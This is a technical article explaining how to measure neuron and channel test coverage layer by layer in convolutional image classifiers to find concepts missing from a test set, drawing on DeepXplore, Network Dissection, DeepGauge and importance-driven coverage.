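# Finding untested concepts in convolutional image classifiers by measuring test coverage layer by layer

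## Test coverage and what the layers of an image classifier detect

Test coverage is a measure, borrowed from software engineering, of how much of a system a set of tests exercises. For an image classifier, it is the share of the network's internal units that a set of test images activates. Testers can compute it for the whole network or for each layer separately. Coverage by layer is of interest because units near the input tend to respond to colours and textures, while units near the output tend to respond to objects and their parts. If a test set activates all the units in the early layers but leaves many in a late layer inactive, it may lack images of a particular concept. A tester who could identify that concept would know which images to add.

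### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A convolutional neural network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes it through a series of layers. The convolutional layers do most of the computation. Each contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a function to the sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, the result for one patch is max(0, Σwx + b). The network repeats this at every position, and the results form a new grid, the activation map, with one value for each region of the image.

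A channel is a filter together with its activation map. Authors use the word "neuron" less consistently. In a convolutional layer, some use it for a whole channel and others for one position in the channel's map.

One layer's activation maps are the input to the next, as Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) explain in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, a survey of ways to visualise these networks. In VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the first layer has 64 channels, each with a map of 224 by 224 values. A filter in the second layer spans a 3-by-3 region in all 64 maps at once, which according to *Automating Image Analysis by Annotating Landmarks with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and one bias. So if one first-layer channel responds to vertical edges and another to green, a second-layer channel can combine them and respond to a vertical edge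 beside something green.

Pooling layers between groups of convolutional layers shrink the maps. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the map's height and width. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, conv5_3, has 512 channels, but each map measures only 14 by 14.

The shrinking affects what a channel can respond to. A value in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which is too small to show a recognisable wheel. After twelve more convolutions and four rounds of pooling, a value in conv5_3 depends on a patch of 196 by 196 pixels, which covers most of the image and is large enough to contain whole objects.

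In the fully connected layers that follow, every unit takes input from the entire previous layer. The final layer produces a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors on labelled images. A channel may come to respond to wheels or snow as a by-product of learning this task, without anyone assigning it that role.

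### From lines of code to neurons

In ordinary software, a coverage tool records which lines and branches ran during the tests and reports the percentages for each file and function. If a function is at 0%, the programmer knows to write a test that calls it. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers that apply the idea to neural networks, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) note that coverage has long served as an indicator of whether tests are adequate. They date the earliest such research to 2017, the year Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*.

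Their starting point was that code coverage is useless here. The program that runs a network executes practically the same lines for every image, and what differs from one image to the next is the numbers flowing through them. When Pei and colleagues fed ten randomly chosen inputs to each of fifteen networks, every network reached 100% line coverage. So they counted neurons instead. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the covered share:

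NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x. (The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where this one has "for some", but the paper's experiments count a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it.) In the paper's toy example, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons, for a coverage of 62.5%.

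To motivate neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues imagined a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces and mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Random tests would seldom include a clown, so the error would go unnoticed. Neuron coverage could miss this error too. An ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron, so both neurons count as covered even if no test includes a clown. The measure can identify single features that the tests never activate, but not untested combinations of features.

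A large test set can still leave many neurons uncovered. Pei and colleagues measured coverage on three networks of increasing size, using all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, apparently with the threshold at 0.75 and each layer's outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The networks have 52, 148 and 268 neurons, so 22, 35 and 44 were left uncovered.

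The percentage doesn't show which layers the 22 are in, so it doesn't help a tester decide what to do about them. They might all be in one layer or spread across several, and the remedy could differ.

The difficulty is worse in larger networks because their layers differ so much in size. Pei and colleagues list 14,888 neurons for VGG-16. That total matches a count of one neuron per channel in the convolutional layers (4,224), one per channel in the pooling layers (1,472), and one per unit in the fully connected layers (9,192). On that count, the fully connected layers make up 62% of the total and the first two convolutional layers together less than 1%. If a test set left half the channels of conv5_3 idle, network-wide coverage would fall by only 3.4 percentage points, even with the pooled copies of their maps included. A tester could easily attribute that drop to noise or a slightly different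 threshold.

Pei and colleagues encountered this unevenness. When they timed how long their tool took to reach 100% coverage, they left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there are "very hard to activate".

In another experiment, they took pairs of MNIST images and counted the neurons that both images activated in the largest of the three networks. Each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. Which neurons an image activates, and which stay idle, therefore depends on what the image shows, at least for digits. But the count pools all the layers, so it doesn't show whether the difference arises early or late in the network.

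### How the detected concepts change with depth

Qin and colleagues and *DeepXplore* both give the usual description of a convolutional network, in which the first layer detects edges and blobs of colour, later layers detect shapes and partial objects, and the network then classifies the image. This matters for testing because some concepts, meaning properties of images that people can name, such as stripes, wheel or snow, are more common than others. Almost any photograph contains edges and several colours, but far fewer contain a wheel. If early channels respond to common concepts and late channels to rarer ones, a handful of photographs should cover most of an early layer, while covering a late layer should require a varied collection.

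In the Broden dataset, an average colour name applies to 59,250 images and an average object class to 491. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden for *Network Dissection*, a method that names a channel by comparing the regions where it is active with the regions where people have marked a concept. These counts give only a rough sense of the difference in frequency, because software labelled the colour of every pixel, while the object labels come from several hand-annotated collections.

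The fullest counts by layer come from the longer version of that work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). It examined AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, trained here to classify scenes into 205 types. Human raters described what each channel responded to, and other raters checked the descriptions. The table gives the number of channels whose descriptions passed the check, by type of concept.

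| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colour and texture account for 96% of the described channels in conv1, 78% in conv2, 44% in conv3, 35% in conv4 and 18% in conv5, while objects and parts rise from 4% to 67%. The shift is gradual. Texture channels are most numerous in conv4, the second-to-last convolutional layer, and object channels already appear in conv2. Going by the described channels, an idle channel in conv5 has roughly a one in five chance of responding to a colour or a texture, but a quarter of the layer's channels have no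 confirmed description.

Deeper networks show a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. This time they counted distinct concepts, so several airplane channels count once. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, had channels for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, compared with 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours two layers earlier. The number of object classes nearly doubles over those two layers, while the number of parts falls slightly and the number of colours stays the same.

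Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different labelling technique in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They labelled the channels of a ResNet50v2, a deeper network that recognises the thousand object classes of ImageNet, using a second model trained on images and text together to match words to the pictures that activate each channel most. Colours and textures again made up a larger share of the labels in the early layers, and animals and objects a larger share in the late ones. The early counts are less reliable than the late ones. In a test of label quality, labels assigned at random scored about 0.5 out of 1 in the first two blocks of the network, which Dreyer and colleagues attribute to a vocabulary that suits those layers poorly.

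The channels in their last layer are also spread unevenly over concepts. Of the 2,048 channels, 146 were labeled "dog", followed by "insect" with 34, "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31. The emphasis on dogs makes sense because ImageNet has many dog breeds. A test set that lacks a single concept, such as dogs, could therefore leave many late channels idle.

But depth alone doesn't produce object channels. Zhou and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as restoring colour to grey images or reordering shuffled image pieces. They found many texture channels and comparatively few object channels in the last convolutional layer of these networks. A tester therefore can't assume that a network's late layers detect objects without checking them.

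Researchers also disagree somewhat about how reliably object channels detect the objects they are named after. One channel of the VGG-16 scene classifier responds to airplanes, although none of the 365 scene labels is "airplane". On ImageNet pictures, a simple threshold on this channel told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. But Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that units other researchers had called object detectors missed many images of the object and gave many false alarms.

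The two results are compatible because a channel can carry information about airplanes even if most images that activate it contain none. Airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's thousand classes, so a channel that errs on 14.4% of airplane images and 14.4% of other images would produce more than 80 false positives for every airplane it detected.

The network's answers also depend on late channels, so it matters whether the tests reach them. In the same VGG-16, the four channels of conv5_3 with the most influence on the class "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When those four were set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most influential channels set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. A serious failure in a few late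 channels can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on one class while having little effect on overall accuracy.

Measuring coverage layer by layer could help a tester find a concept missing from the test set, such as airplanes. The training data includes airfields, hangars and runways, and photographs of these places don't always contain an airplane. A tester could assemble a set with the right number of images for every class, happen to pick empty runways, and see nothing wrong in the class counts. Coverage would be high in the early layers, since empty runways have plenty of edges and colours. The airplane channel in conv5_3 would probably stay idle, which would suggest that the test set has no airplanes, provided that other explanations for the idle channel can be ruled out.

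## Measuring the coverage of each layer

A layer profile is the list of coverage values that a test set achieves, one for each layer. To compute it, a tester chooses the layers, runs the test images through the network and records the activation maps. The tester then reduces each map to one number, scales the numbers so that different channels are comparable, and checks which of them exceed a threshold. As in the neuron coverage of Pei and colleagues, one image above the threshold is enough for a channel to count as covered. Dividing the number of covered channels by the number of channels in the layer gives the layer's coverage:

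Cov_l(T) = |{c ∈ C_l : s_c(x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |C_l|

Here C_l is the set of channels in layer l, and s_c(x) is the scaled value of channel c on image x. As before, T is the set of test images and t is the threshold.

The pseudocode below scales each channel by the range of values it takes on a reference set, usually the training images, and counts how many test images activate each channel.

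```
for each chosen layer L:
    r = reduce(maps of L on the reference images)   # one number per image and channel
    low[L], high[L] = smallest and largest r, for each channel
    count[L] = 0, for each channel

for each batch of test images:
    run the network on the batch
    for each chosen layer L:
        r = reduce(maps of L)
        s = (r - low[L]) / (high[L] - low[L])        # s = 0 where high equals low
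        count[L] += number of images with s > t, for each channel

for each chosen layer L:
    coverage[L] = (channels with count[L] > 0) / (all channels in L)
```

Existing tools already do most of this. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, part of a security toolkit for Huawei's deep-learning framework, keeps a table of covered channels for each layer and updates it after every batch, but returns only the share for all layers together. A tester can get each layer's coverage from the tables with a few extra lines of code. For MATLAB, matlab-deep-learning's *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks* (2022) returns both the coverage of each layer and a weighted average. The dnn-tip library from testingautomated-usi returns a list of true and false values, one per neuron for this criterion, so the tester can see which neurons are idle.

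The coverage calculation should handle whole batches at once. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) found that the released code for most coverage criteria loops over neurons one at a time, and that tests guided by these criteria spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. Rewriting the code as matrix operations made the calculation more than 100 times faster.

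The tester has to make a choice at nearly every step, and the same images can produce very different profiles depending on these choices.

### Choosing the layers

A convolutional layer is best recorded after its activation function, because the next layer receives that output. Before ReLU, a channel can have large negative values. In an example from MathWorks, the first convolutional layer of a network produced values from about −2,985 to 2,723 for one photograph.

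Negative values can make an inactive channel look active in two ways. The MATLAB tool compares the absolute value with the threshold, so if a tester records the layer before ReLU, a channel with a strongly negative output counts as active even though ReLU then sets that output to zero. Rescaling can also raise an output of zero above the threshold. If −2,985 becomes 0 and 2,723 becomes 1, an output of zero becomes 0.52, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

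In residual networks such as ResNet, each block adds its input to the output of its convolutions and then applies a ReLU. The natural place to record activations is after this ReLU, because the next block receives that output. A tester who also wants to measure the channels inside a block can record them after their own ReLU and report them as separate layers.

Recording every intermediate result counts the same channels more than once. Pei and colleagues list 94,059 neurons for ResNet50, but its convolutional layers have only 26,560 channels. The larger total matches a count that includes the channels again after normalisation (a rescaling step that follows each convolution), after ReLU, and after each addition. One idle channel can therefore lower coverage several times.

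### Reducing each map to one number

The two usual ways to reduce a map to a single value are to take its maximum or its mean. A fully connected unit already has one value per image, so it doesn't need this step.

Taking the maximum makes channels in layers with large maps more likely to count as active. A 112 by 112 map has 12,544 positions, while a late 7 by 7 map has only 49. Suppose each position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold on a given image, independently of the others. A channel with the large map would be active on practically every image, and a channel with the small map on about 5% of them. The real gap is smaller, because neighbouring positions depend on overlapping patches of the image and tend to respond together. The gap also shrinks as the test set grows. Over 100 images the small map has 4,900 positions in total, and the probability that its channel is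 covered rises to 99%.

The mean doesn't depend on the size of the map in this way. If a channel has the value 2 at a tenth of its positions and zero elsewhere, its mean is about 0.2 whether the map has 12,544 positions or 49. Both MindSpore and the MATLAB tool use the mean.

But averaging makes responses to small things hard to detect. MindSpore's default threshold is 0.1. If a channel responds to a distant wheel at one position of a 7-by-7 map and outputs zero elsewhere, its value there must exceed 4.9 for the mean to exceed 0.1. A channel that responds to a texture filling the picture needs only a value slightly above 0.1 at every position. So averaging can lower the coverage of late layers too, because more of their channels respond to objects and parts, which often take up little of the image.

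The maximum is probably better for finding missing concepts, since a photograph with a small wheel in one corner does contain a wheel. The tester can weaken its bias towards early layers by scaling each channel by that channel's range on the reference set. An early channel's highest reference value is then also a maximum over 12,544 positions, so a test image has to produce a stronger response to come close to it.

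### Scaling the values

The same threshold can be very strict for one channel and very lenient for another if their outputs differ greatly in size. For example, a threshold of 0.1 is easy to exceed for a channel that ranges from 0 to 1,000, but impossible for one that never exceeds 0.05. MindSpore's basic neuron coverage nevertheless compares the unscaled mean with the threshold.

Pei and colleagues scaled the values within each layer, separately for each image:

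scaled output = (out − min(out)) / (max(out) − min(out))

Here, `out` is the list of outputs of all the neurons in the layer. If three channels output 2, 10 and 4 on an image, the scaled values are 0, 1 and 0.25. A faint, nearly blank image that produces 0.2, 1 and 0.4 has the same scaled values. The strongest channel in the layer always gets a 1, however weak its response, so every image covers at least one channel in every layer.

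The result for a channel therefore depends on the other channels in its layer. Suppose a wheel channel never outputs more than 2, while another channel in the layer reaches 10 on every image and the lowest output is always 0. The wheel channel's scaled value can't exceed 0.2, so at a threshold of 0.5 it stays uncovered even if the test set is full of wheels. This may affect late layers more because they tend to have more channels, and the largest of 512 outputs is usually further above the rest than the largest of 64. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen ImageNet photographs covered only 1.5% of VGG-16's neurons at a threshold of 0.75. This is probably partly because few neurons reach the top quarter of their layer's range.

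The order of scaling and averaging also affects measured coverage. The MATLAB tool rescales first and then averages over positions. A channel then reaches 0.75 only if its average over the whole map is at least three-quarters of the way from the layer's lowest single-position value to its highest. A fully connected layer has no positions to average over, so its strongest unit always gets a 1. Scaling first therefore tends to lower the coverage of convolutional layers compared with fully connected ones.

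The alternative is to scale each channel by its own range on the reference set, as the pseudocode does:

s_c(x) = (r_c(x) − low_c) / (high_c − low_c)

Here r_c(x) is the reduced value of channel c on image x, and low_c and high_c are the lowest and highest values of r_c on the reference set. *DeepGauge* (2018), which introduced several finer coverage criteria, defines such a range for every neuron. A scaled value of 0.5 means that an image activates the channel halfway up its own range, regardless of the other channels in the layer. At a threshold of 0.5, any image that brings the output of the wheel channel, which peaks at 2, above 1 would cover that channel.

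This method needs a reference set that includes the rare concepts. If the training images contain no wheels, the wheel channel's range will reflect only its weak responses to other things, and a test image could cover the channel without showing a wheel. A single unusual training image can cause the opposite problem by making high_c so large that ordinary wheels no longer reach the threshold. Replacing the largest value with a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, would reduce this effect, but it could also discard the few images that show a very rare concept. Channels that have the same value on every reference image need separate treatment, because the formula would divide by zero for them.

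A compromise is to set a separate threshold for each layer. *FakeSpotter* (2019), a method for detecting AI-generated faces, sets each layer's threshold to its average neuron output on the training inputs. This adjusts for differences between layers, but a channel whose outputs are small compared with the rest of its layer is still hard to cover.

Scaling per channel seems better than the other methods for finding missing concepts, because it compares the test images with images already known to activate each channel.

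### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged, but the size of the fall can be surprising. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured neuron coverage at four thresholds with their tool DNNCov. The table shows their results for three small classifiers of handwritten digits (the LeNets) and for ResNet20, which sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They tested each network on its full standard test set of 10,000 images.

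| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.58% | 96.12% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.90% | 76.09% | 85.66% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30.95% | 63.77% | 74.03% | 99.16% |
| 0.75 | 23.81% | 59.42% | 67.05% | 13.99% |

On the same images, ResNet20 has the highest coverage of the four networks at a threshold of 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75. Its coverage drops from 99.16% to 13.99%, so about 85% of its neurons reached their highest value between the two thresholds. One possible cause is that the count includes layers recorded before ReLU and rescaled, where an output of zero can end up near 0.5, as in the MathWorks example.

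In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a similarly large effect in deeper networks tested on CIFAR-10. ResNet50's coverage fell from 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 to 83.78% at 0.6 and 20.36% at 0.9. The ranking of networks also changed with the threshold. At 0.45, ResNet50 had slightly higher coverage than the shallower ResNet18 (97.95% against 97.26%), but at 0.75 its coverage was much lower (58.88% against 75.36%).

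Li and colleagues' LeNet results add little to those of Usman and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.75, both groups report identical figures for all three LeNets, so they may have used the same trained networks. But Li and colleagues also tested LeNet-1 at 0.9 and again found 23.81% coverage. The LeNet-1 percentages are consistent with a total of 42 neurons, ten of which are covered at both thresholds. Since there are ten digit classes, the covered neurons could be the output units, with every convolutional channel uncovered. Confirming this would require coverage figures for each layer, because the pooled figure combines them.

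Thresholds from different studies aren't comparable either. Pei and colleagues reported 57.7% coverage for a LeNet-1 on the same 10,000 digits, apparently also at a threshold of 0.75. Their network was more accurate (98.33% against 90.6%), and their total included ten more neurons. Even if all ten were covered, including them would raise the other network's coverage only from 10 of 42 neurons to 20 of 52, or 38.5%. The rest of the difference must come from the trained weights or from details of the calculation, such as scaling.

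There is no accepted rule for choosing the threshold. Yuan and colleagues found that coverage is highly sensitive to such settings and noted that earlier work gives hardly any guidance on choosing them. Guo and colleagues list standardised evaluation and tool support among the field's open problems. Yuan and colleagues also point out that a channel below the threshold may still influence the network's answer. With a threshold of 0.5, a channel at 0.4 counts as idle, but the next layer still receives its output.

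Testers should report each layer's coverage at several thresholds, for example 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They should also state which layers they measured, how they reduced each channel's activation map to one number, and how they scaled that number. The additional thresholds take almost no extra work, because a tester can run the test set through the network once and save the highest scaled value each channel reaches. A layer's coverage at any threshold is then the share of its channels whose saved value is above that threshold. If a late layer has much lower coverage than the early ones at all three thresholds, the gap is less likely to be an artefact of the threshold. If the gap appears at only one threshold, the tester should look at the saved values before collecting new images.

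### Counting how many images activate each channel

Coverage is the same whether one photograph out of 10,000 contains an airplane and activates the airplane channel, or 500 do. Coverage also stops rising early. Usman and colleagues found that, for LeNet-5, 1,000 of the 10,000 test images were enough to reach the maximum neuron coverage.

For this reason DNNCov also records how many tests activate each neuron. It reports the minimum, maximum, average and spread of these counts, and displays them in a web browser as a map of the network. Each layer is a column of neurons, coloured from white for the fewest tests to red for the most. In the published example, a network of 19 neurons in five layers, fewer tests activated the neurons in the last layer than those in the first, and one neuron in the second layer was never active. A tester can see from the map which layers the tests exercise only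 lightly, even if every neuron in them is covered.

However, the counts that Usman and colleagues published for individual neurons are probably wrong. In their sets of 800 and 1,000 images, no neuron's count exceeds 255. For one set of 800, the average count is 86.0 at a threshold of 0.5 but 40.9 at a threshold of 0, which is impossible because any value above 0.5 is also above 0. Both results would occur if the counter restarted from zero after reaching 255. A neuron active on all 1,000 images would then have a count of 232, which is the highest count listed at threshold 0 for one of the 1,000-image sets. A new implementation can avoid this problem by storing the counts in a larger number format.

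### A worked example

An imaginary network classifies photographs and has four residual blocks, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. A tester records the output of each block, takes the maximum over positions, scales each channel by its range on the training images, and sets the threshold at 0.5. The test set produces the following profile.

| | Channels | Covered | Idle | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
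| Block 1 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 100% |
| Block 2 | 128 | 126 | 2 | 98.4% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 230 | 26 | 89.8% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 338 | 174 | 66.0% |
| All blocks | 960 | 758 | 202 | 79.0% |

The pooled figure of 79.0% is the average of the four coverage values, weighted by the number of channels. Block 4 has the most influence because it contains more than half of the channels. The unweighted average is 88.6%, which would make the weakness in block 4 harder to notice. Neither average shows that 174 of the 202 idle channels are in block 4.

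Another test set could have the same pooled coverage but a different profile. If it covered 51, 101, 202 and 404 channels in the four blocks, the total would again be 758, but coverage would be between 78% and 80% in every block. The 13 idle channels in block 1 would then be the more surprising result, since an early layer should be the easiest to cover. They might be idle because all the images are black and white, or because the test program prepares images differently from the training program.

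In the original profile, the early blocks are of little concern, so the tester can concentrate on block 4. The counts for that block show which 174 channels were idle, and any that only one or two images activated. The tester would repeat the calculation at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 to check that block 4 still has the lowest coverage. Its coverage of 66.0% may understate how well the images test the block, since even the training images may be unable to activate some of the 174 channels above the threshold.

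## Coverage criteria that look at value ranges and groups of channels

Neuron coverage treats an image that brings a wheel channel barely over the threshold the same as one that brings it to its maximum. It also doesn't measure whether any image activates two channels together, as in the red-nosed clown example.

Researchers have proposed several finer criteria. Some divide the range of values that a channel can take, while others count combinations of channels or measure how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. Most can give a value for each layer, but few let a tester trace a low value to particular channels, which is necessary for finding a missing concept.

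### Value ranges and rankings

Three of the criteria in *DeepGauge* use each neuron's range of values on the training images. The formulas below apply these criteria to the channels of one layer, with r_c(x), low_c and high_c defined as before.

k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each channel's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the test images reach:

KMNC_l(T) = Σ_{c ∈ C_l} (sections of c that T reaches) / (k × |C_l|)

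Suppose k is 10 and the test images produce values only in the four lowest sections of the wheel channel's range. The channel then contributes 4/10, and the tester can see that no image activated it strongly. The empty top sections are the ones that suggest a missing concept, because any photograph without a wheel will fill the low sections. The highest value each channel reaches on the test set gives the same information more directly.

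The choice of k also limits how much coverage a test set can reach. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) set k to 1,000 in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*. Each image falls into only one section per channel, so at that setting 100 images can cover at most 10% of the sections, however varied they are.

Two other criteria count values outside the training range. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the share of channels that some test image pushes above their highest training value. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) also counts values below the lowest one:

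SNAC_l(T) = |{c ∈ C_l : r_c(x) > high_c for some x ∈ T}| / |C_l|

NBC_l(T) = (channels that go above high_c + channels that go below low_c) / (2 × |C_l|)

After ReLU, many channels output zero on some training image and can't go any lower. If that is true of every channel in a layer, neuron boundary coverage (NBC) can't exceed 50% for that layer.

A low value on these two criteria doesn't indicate a gap in the test set. When Yuan and colleagues ran the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through a ResNet50, both criteria were zero, as expected if the test images resemble the training images. High values indicate unusual inputs. For the digit classifier LeNet-5, Gerasimou and colleagues found that SNAC rose from 13.8% to 83.2% when they added adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. But SNAC stayed at 13.8% when they added images from a different attack that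 makes subtler changes.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) ranks the channels of a layer by their output on each image and counts those that ever reach the top k:

TKNC_l(T) = |{c ∈ C_l : c is among the k strongest in layer l for some x ∈ T}| / |C_l|

TKNC needs no threshold or training range and gives a value for each layer. But it has the same weakness as scaling within a layer, because a channel with small outputs may never reach the top k. A related criterion, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different sets of top-ranked neurons. With k at 10, each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images produced a different pattern in ResNet50, so the count equaled the number of images.

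### Combinations within and between layers

The clown example calls for a criterion that counts channels in groups. Software testers have long used combinatorial testing, in which a test set must try every combination of settings for every pair (or every three, or four) of a program's options. DeepCT applies this idea to the neurons of a layer. For pairs of channels, each either active or idle, the coverage would be

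Pairs_l(T) = (active/idle combinations that T reaches) / (4 × |C_l| × (|C_l| − 1) / 2)

If one channel responds to noses and another to red, the combination "both active" stays uncovered until some image shows a red nose. An uncovered combination also gives the tester two specific channels to investigate. But a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, each with four combinations of active and inactive, which makes 523,264 combinations in total. For groups of three, the total is about 178 million. Many of these combinations may never occur in a real photograph because the concepts don't appear together.

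Another approach borrows from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome on its own. According to Gerasimou and colleagues, the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 demands it for the most safety-critical components. The version for neural networks, sign-sign coverage, looks at pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. It requires two inputs between which both neurons change sign, while the other neurons in the earlier layer keep theirs:

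SS_l(T) = (pairs (c, d) for which T contains two such inputs) / (|C_l| × |C_{l+1}|)

Here c is a channel in layer l and d a channel in the next layer, so each value belongs to two neighbouring layers. Two 512-channel layers have 262,144 such pairs. Many channels will almost always differ in sign between two photographs, so an ordinary test set would probably cover hardly any pairs. The criterion makes more sense for a tool that generates test images by making small changes to existing ones. Yuan and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the calculation was infeasible for modern networks.

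Cluster-based coverage treats a layer's outputs as a point in space. An image starts a new cluster if its point is farther than a chosen distance from all existing clusters, and the coverage is the number of clusters. The suitable distance varies greatly between networks. Yuan and colleagues found that a distance of 10 worked for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it put every image in its own cluster, so they raised it a hundredfold. Neuron path coverage follows chains of influential neurons through several layers and groups similar chains, so it doesn't give a coverage value for a single layer.

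### Importance-Driven Coverage

Importance-Driven Coverage (IDC) keeps the number of combinations manageable by considering only a few neurons. Gerasimou and colleagues implemented it in a tool called DeepImportance. The tester chooses one layer and a number m, and the tool selects the m neurons in that layer that contribute most to the network's answers. In a convolutional layer, each channel counts as one neuron.

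The selection uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's decisions. It starts with the score that the network gives a class before softmax and passes this score backwards through the layers. Each neuron hands its share, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. For a fully connected layer, the rule is

R_j = Σ_k [a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik + ε)] × R_k

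Here a_j is the output of neuron j, w_jk is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, R_k is the relevance of neuron k, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Other layer types have their own versions of the rule. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

For example, suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons feed into it. Neuron A has an output of 2 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 2. Neuron B has an output of 1 and a weight of 4, so it contributes 4. A therefore receives a relevance of 2 and B receives 4, although a threshold on outputs alone would have favoured A because its output is higher.

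DeepImportance adds up each neuron's relevance over many images and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals. It then sorts each selected neuron's training values into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby numbers. A wheel channel might have one cluster near zero, from images without wheels, and another around 8, from images with them. To choose the number of clusters, the tool tries several and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score:

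silhouette = average over training images of (B − A) / max(A, B)

A is the average distance from an image's value to the other values in its cluster, and B is the average distance to the values in the nearest other cluster. The score approaches 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart.

The coverage targets are all the possible combinations of one cluster from each selected neuron. Each test image falls into the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its values:

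IDC(T) = (combinations that at least one image in T falls into) / (k_1 × k_2 × … × k_m)

Here k_1 to k_m are the numbers of clusters of the selected neurons. Six neurons with two clusters each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Selecting all 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give 2⁸⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations.

Gerasimou and colleagues used 4 to 12 neurons in their experiments, typically with two to four clusters each. With 12 neurons, the number of combinations ranged from 4,096 to 69,984. Each image can fall into only one combination, so 10,000 images can cover at most about 14% of 69,984 combinations. Coverage falls quickly as the number of neurons, m, grows. On the digit classifier LeNet-4, the same test images covered 58.8% of the combinations with six neurons, 26.9% with eight and 13.5% with ten. An IDC value is therefore hard to interpret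 unless the tester also reports m.

To check the selection, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the pixels most relevant to the network's answer and measured how far the neurons' outputs moved. On LeNet-4, the selected neurons' outputs moved by 4.79 on average, compared with 1.09 for neurons chosen at random. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the same relevance technique to choose both the pixels and the neurons. Neurons and pixels that the technique links to the same answer would be expected to be linked to each other.

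Another experiment tested whether IDC responds to meaningful changes. The researchers added noise to the 2% most relevant pixels of each image, or to the same number of random pixels, and combined each altered set with the original test set. IDC was higher for the relevant pixels on every network, while most other criteria were higher for the random ones. But the differences in IDC were small. With six neurons on LeNet-4, IDC was 65.8% for relevant pixels and 64.2% for random ones, each with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over five runs. The gap was clearer on Dave-2, a network that steers a car from camera images, where IDC was 28.5% for relevant pixels and 26.0% for random ones.

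IDC gives a value for each layer, and on small digit classifiers the value was higher in late layers than in the first. But the way it selects neurons is a serious drawback for finding a missing concept. It totals relevance over many images, so a channel that matters for only a few of them gets a low total. An airplane channel in a scene classifier could be decisive for photographs of airfields and still miss the top 12 out of 512. IDC is better suited to checking whether a test set combines the main features in varied ways, though an uncovered combination may be one that no real image can produce.

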